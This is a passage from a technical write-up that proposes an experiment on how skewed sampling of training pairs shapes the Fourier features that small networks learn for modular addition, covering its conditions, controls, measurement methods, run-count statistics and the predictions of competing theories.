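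When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its logits rose and fell with a period of 10 and also tended to be higher for smaller answers, which they connect to its errors on large operands. A preference for numbers that are common in text could cause this tendency even if the periodic features were intact, but they did not test that explanation.

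*Benford's Curse* reports a related bias on seven numerical tasks designed so that every digit was equally common in the correct answers. The models still produced too many small digits, and the skew was stronger at the first wrong digit. This is evidence that the training distribution affects the output, though the match between the two distributions does not prove that one caused the other.

Later training can change how this bias appears. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) examines whether models give numbers the probabilities that a prompt implies. It estimates how common each number is from a public corpus of 3 trillion tokens, because the models' developers had not published details of their training data. When the numbers in a prompt differed more in how common they were, probabilities tended to be less accurate in base models, which have only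 been pretrained, but more accurate in models further trained to follow instructions.

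## How a direct test could be designed

A direct test would train the same network many times on the same pairs, changing only how often each pair appears in training. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The design below is a proposal, and numbers without a named source were calculated for it.

### What stays fixed

The proposed test uses the two-layer ReLU network from the early-training equations, with p = 97 and small random starting weights. For each random seed, the experimenter picks 80% of the table, about 7,530 pairs, as a training pool. Every condition reuses that pool and the same starting weights, except the structured gaps, which need their own pools. A 30% pool would be worse because small random subsets contain stronger accidental patterns like those a skew creates on purpose.

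Mirror images such as (3, 7) and (7, 3) should enter or leave the pool together, because a network trained on one can use it to answer the other. For this reason, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* reports a separate score for held-out pairs whose mirror images are also held out.

Runs must be long enough for rare pairs to appear. With 50,000 updates on batches of 1,024, a run draws about 51 million pairs. If both operands follow Zipf's law, the rarest pair still appears about 250 times, compared with about 6,800 times for each pair under uniform sampling.

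A pilot experiment should set the network's width, because frequency selection is visible only if the network drops most frequencies. The 512-neuron network of He and colleagues dropped none. Nanda's transformer kept five, and *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) analyses a transformer with the same five, so it adds little independent evidence about the usual number. One-block transformers in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* used 7 to 13 of 56 frequencies when they reached 50% held-out accuracy. The experimenter should therefore train under uniform sampling first and choose a width at which about 5 of the 48 frequencies survive. The experimenter should then repeat the main conditions with at least 384 neurons, the width at which the margin theorem starts to apply.

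Stochastic gradient descent with momentum is closest to the early-training theory. A second series with AdamW would allow comparison with Gilley's results. Weight decay values do not carry over between optimisers. Wang and colleagues needed about 1,000 times as much under AdamW as under Adam. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, AdamW led to grokking within 20,000 epochs at only one of four decay values. The pilot should find two values at which uniform training generalises, one strong and one weak, because margin theory and the memorisation account predict different effects from weaker decay.

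### One change at a time

Each condition changes one feature of the sampling:

- One operand is skewed. Here b follows Zipf's law with exponent 1 and a stays uniform, which keeps the answers balanced.
- Both operands are skewed, independently of each other.
- Whole pairs are skewed. The experimenter assigns Zipf weights to the pairs in random order, then rescales the rows, columns and answer groups in turn until each has a total of 1/97. The rescaling removes the accidental skew in residues and answers, and it caps the commonest pair at about 1% of draws.
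- The operands are correlated. As before, b lies within five of a in 90% of draws.
- Some differences b − a are missing. Training samples uniformly from the pairs that remain, and a random set of equal size serves as the comparison.

The last condition needs two versions. For p = 97, the first version keeps the 49 differences from −24 to 24, which creates a strong wave with a coefficient of 0.63 at frequency 1. The second follows *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* and keeps only differences that are nonzero squares modulo p. This leaves 48 differences and 4,656 pairs, and the coefficient is 0.09 or 0.11 at every frequency. Comparing the two versions would separate the effect of a structured gap from the effect of a strong wave.

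*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* partly tested the squares version by training 512-neuron networks on it at p = 101 with an unusual optimiser. After 40,000 updates, the networks scored 25% to 47% on the missing pairs, but a new output layer fitted to the same hidden features, using only training pairs, scored 100%. The features therefore supported addition on the missing pairs before the networks could do it. The networks had not yet fitted every training pair, so the trial does not show the final result of training.

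### Controls

Sorted and shuffled ranks use the same 97 probabilities, so a difference between their results cannot come from the amount of inequality. If sorted runs favour low frequencies, and runs on a given shuffle favour the frequencies where that shuffle has large coefficients, the preference follows the input distribution's Fourier coefficients. If both arrangements harm performance on rare pairs equally, inequality is the more likely cause. The comparison needs several shuffles, with many runs on each.

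With one-hot inputs and independently drawn starting weights, assigning the ranks in steps of five adds little information because it only renames the residues of the sorted arrangement. Any preference for frequency 1 must therefore move to frequency 39, and a different result would point to a programming error. Assigning the ranks this way becomes a useful test if the inputs carry an order, as digits or points on a circle do.

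Weighting the loss over the whole pool, instead of sampling pairs non-uniformly, removes minibatch noise and the long gaps between appearances of a rare pair. An effect that depends on the noise or the gaps should therefore appear only under sampling, and with AdamW the optimiser's rescaling could produce such a difference by itself. Effects that appear under both methods don't depend on the noise or the gaps.

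A quadratic activation removes the linear term that gives some frequencies their early advantage. If the early preference appears with ReLU but not with the quadratic, the first-order terms are the likely cause, provided nothing else changes between the two runs. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* includes a quadratic network but notes that its optimiser also differed. The absolute value |h| would be a closer control, because it removes only ReLU's linear term.

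The last control, a uniform set matched for effective sample size, tests whether skewed data behave like a smaller dataset. For two Zipf operands, the matched set has only about 200 pairs in most pools, so a network trained on it will almost certainly fail. If the skewed run succeeds, the many light pairs must have helped. If it fails too, the comparison does little to explain why. Adding a milder skew solves this problem. With an exponent of 0.5 for both operands, the matched set has about 3,400 pairs, over a third of the table, and a network could plausibly learn addition from it. If the skewed run then failed where the matched set succeeded, that would show that the unequal sampling itself does harm.

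### Measuring Fourier structure

#### Inverse participation ratio

This ratio measures how concentrated a neuron's weights are on a few frequencies. For input weights with Fourier transform û, the share of power at frequency k is

q(k) = |û(k)|² / Σ |û(l)|², summed over l = 1 to 48

and the ratio is

IPR = Σ q(k)², summed over k = 1 to 48.

A single frequency gives 1, two equal frequencies give 0.5, and random weights give about 0.04. Wang and colleagues measure sparsity by the largest q(k) alone.

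Published values of the ratio follow different conventions. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) take a value of about 1/2 to indicate one frequency per neuron. At p = 113, they found averages of 0.43 in networks that grokked and 0.53 in networks that generalised without the delay. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives 1 for the ideal solution. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean a single pure wave or an equal mixture of two, so any report of the ratio must state its formula.

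The distribution over neurons is more useful than the average. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) shows it shifting to high values with grokking for p = 97. If skewed sampling made half the neurons memorise and left the rest periodic, the histogram would have two peaks, but the average could look as if every neuron had become slightly less periodic. The histogram should exclude neurons that hardly affect the output. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer had outgoing weights below a tenth of the layer's average.

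The experimenter should calculate the ratio and the strongest frequency separately for each neuron's two sets of input weights and its output weights. The theory predicts that with correlated operands, the input weights start at twice the frequency of the output weights, and a combined score would hide this difference.

#### Fourier fraction

Periodic weights do not guarantee that a network adds, since a neuron can follow a wave in a and ignore b. The Fourier fraction, the measure of hidden activations in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, checks for dependence on the sum. Let h(a, b) be a neuron's activation, h̄ its average over the table, and m(c) its average over the p pairs whose answer is c. Then

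A_H = p Σ (m(c) − h̄)² / Σ (h(a, b) − h̄)²

where the upper sum runs over all neurons and answers, and the lower one over all neurons and pairs.

The fraction is 1 if every neuron depends only on a + b. A random pattern of activations gives 1/(p + 1) on average, or about 0.01 for p = 97. Even the maximum-margin network reaches only 2/5. Squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) produces waves in a + b and a − b with amplitude 1, and waves in 2a and 2b with amplitude 1/2. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the wave in a + b has 1/(1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/5 of the total power.

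The fraction can stay low even when a network generalizes well. In ReLU networks at p = 31, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* found that it rose only from about 0.02 to 0.12 while held-out accuracy climbed from zero to above 90%. Values from the non-uniform runs should therefore be compared with those from the uniform runs. Correlated operands might also encourage features of a − b, and replacing a + b with a − b in the formula gives a control for these.

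#### Keeping and removing frequencies

Neither score shows whether the network uses its waves. To find out, the experimenter ranks the frequencies by their total power in the input weights, deletes some of them from both sets of input weights, and measures accuracy again. *Grokking Can Be Steered* did this at p = 31, where there are 15 frequencies, and compared the strongest frequencies with random ones over five seeds:

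| Change to the input weights | Strongest 6 frequencies | Random 6 frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only these | 86% | 40% |
| Remove these | 19% | 62% |

A third choice in the skewed runs is to remove the frequencies that the sampling favours. A network might keep strong low-frequency waves only because they once helped it predict the answer from the input a. If so, removing them should barely reduce accuracy on the uniform table.

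#### Histogram of selected frequencies

The same procedure defines which frequencies count as selected. The experimenter adds frequencies, strongest first, until the network recovers 95% of its full accuracy, and counts the added frequencies as selected. The histogram then shows how many runs selected each frequency. If the network is wide and keeps every frequency, the histogram is flat because every run selects all of them, so the experimenter instead measures the share of neurons at each frequency. The near-even spread in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* is the baseline for uniform sampling on that measure.

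#### When to measure

Testing the early-training theory requires measurements from early in training. With a uniform and b skewed, a network that assigns equal probability to every answer has a loss of log 97, or about 4.57, and one that has learned the best guess from a alone has a loss of about 3.66. The frequencies should appear in the predicted order as the loss falls between those two levels. For the correlated operands, the lower level is about 2.93.

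A single checkpoint from the end of training is not enough. In the AdamW runs of *Grokking Can Be Steered*, two measures of how evenly the neurons contributed ranged from 0.02 to 0.77 over the last 30,000 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 94%. Averages over many late checkpoints would be more reliable, and the full series would reveal cycles like Gilley's.

### Equal weights and training weights

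The experimenter should calculate accuracy and the Fourier fraction twice, once over the full table with equal weights and once with the training probabilities. Under a skewed distribution, a neuron that ignores one operand can look as if it responds to the sum. Suppose b follows the sorted Zipf law and a neuron computes a wave of frequency 1 that depends only on a. Since b is usually small, a + b is usually close to a. The neuron's Fourier fraction is therefore 0.59² = 0.35 under the training distribution, close to the maximum-margin network's 2/5, even though it is zero with equal weights.

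Correlated operands make the problem worse. A neuron that computes a frequency-2 wave in a alone scores 0.87² = 0.76 on the training distribution but again zero on the full table.

Weighting all pairs equally can also hide memorisation. Pairs with the two most common values of b make up 2% of the table but 29% of the draws, so they weigh heavily in the training loss. A network could memorise all of them with little effect on its full-table scores. The test should therefore report accuracy separately for common, rare and held-out pairs.

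### How many runs

If each run keeps 5 of the 48 frequencies and all are equally likely to be kept, a given frequency has a 5/48 chance, or 10.4%, of appearing in each run. Over 100 runs it appears 10.4 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.104 × 0.896) = 3.05. Twenty appearances would be 9.6 above the average, or about three standard deviations.

Twenty appearances in 100 runs would be good evidence for a frequency named in advance, since chance produces 20 or more only 0.3% of the time. It would be weak evidence if the experimenter looked through all 48 frequencies and reported the most common one, because at least one of them reaches 20 by chance in about 14% of experiments. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of tests, raises the requirement to 22 appearances. A frequency with a true rate of 20% reaches 22 in only about 35% of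 experiments with 100 runs. With 200 runs the requirement is 36 appearances, and the same frequency reaches it in nearly 80% of experiments.

Using the theory to choose which frequencies to test takes less compute. For the sorted Zipf law, these are frequencies 1 to 12. If training did not favor them, 100 runs would select them 125 times in total on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. An increase in their average selection rate from 10.4% to just 12.8% would therefore be about three standard deviations, and checking for it would require only one test.

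These calculations treat a run's five frequencies as a random draw, but some combinations may work better together than others. The renaming symmetry allows a test without that assumption. If sampling has no effect, multiplying all of a run's frequencies by the same random nonzero number modulo 97 gives an equally likely set of frequencies. Doing this to every run thousands of times shows how large a preference can arise by chance. The test must count each run, rather than each neuron, as one observation, because neurons in the same network influence one another.

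### Predictions

According to the memorisation account, weight decay favours memorising common pairs and giving up on the rest. The earlier comparison of hand-built solutions gives rough predictions for this account, based on the highest weight decay at which each solution still lowers the loss by more than it adds to the weight penalty. With one Zipf operand, this limit is higher for memorising any one of the 194 pairs that contain either of the operand's two most common values than for the full Fourier solution. In the correlated condition, the limits are nearly equal, at 0.00032 for memorising a near-diagonal pair and 0.00029 for the Fourier solution. With missing differences, the limit for memorising a pair is 0.00008, well below the limit for the Fourier solution. These limits assume a special weight penalty and training on all the pairs, so their order matters more than their values.

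An early preference that later fades would not count against the early-training theory, which covers only the start.

| Condition | Early-training theory | Margin theory | Memorisation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All frequencies equally likely | Fourier features | Fourier features |
| One Zipf operand, sorted | Low frequencies lead early with ReLU, with no such head start for a quadratic | Fourier features, whatever the weights | Strong decay favours memorising pairs with the commonest values |
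| One Zipf operand, shuffled | The strongest frequencies of that shuffle lead | Same as sorted | Same as sorted |
| Two Zipf operands | Frequencies mix, with no simple order | Fourier features, but slower to reach | Common pairs memorised, rare pairs lost |
| Skewed pairs, balanced totals | Early growth in patterns that are not waves | Fourier features | Common pairs memorised |
| Correlated operands | Frequency 1 in the output weights, 2 in the input weights | Fourier features, since coverage is complete | Close to a tie |
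| 49 neighbouring differences | Same pairing of frequencies 1 and 2 | Low frequencies favoured, no guarantee on missing pairs | Little memorisation |
| 48 square differences | No frequency stands out | No guarantee on missing pairs | Little memorisation |
| **Result that would count against it** | Early growth with ReLU does not follow the coefficients, or follows them just as strongly with a quadratic | Fourier features vanish despite full coverage, and neither weaker decay nor longer training restores them | Common pairs lose accuracy along with rare ones, or weaker decay makes no difference |
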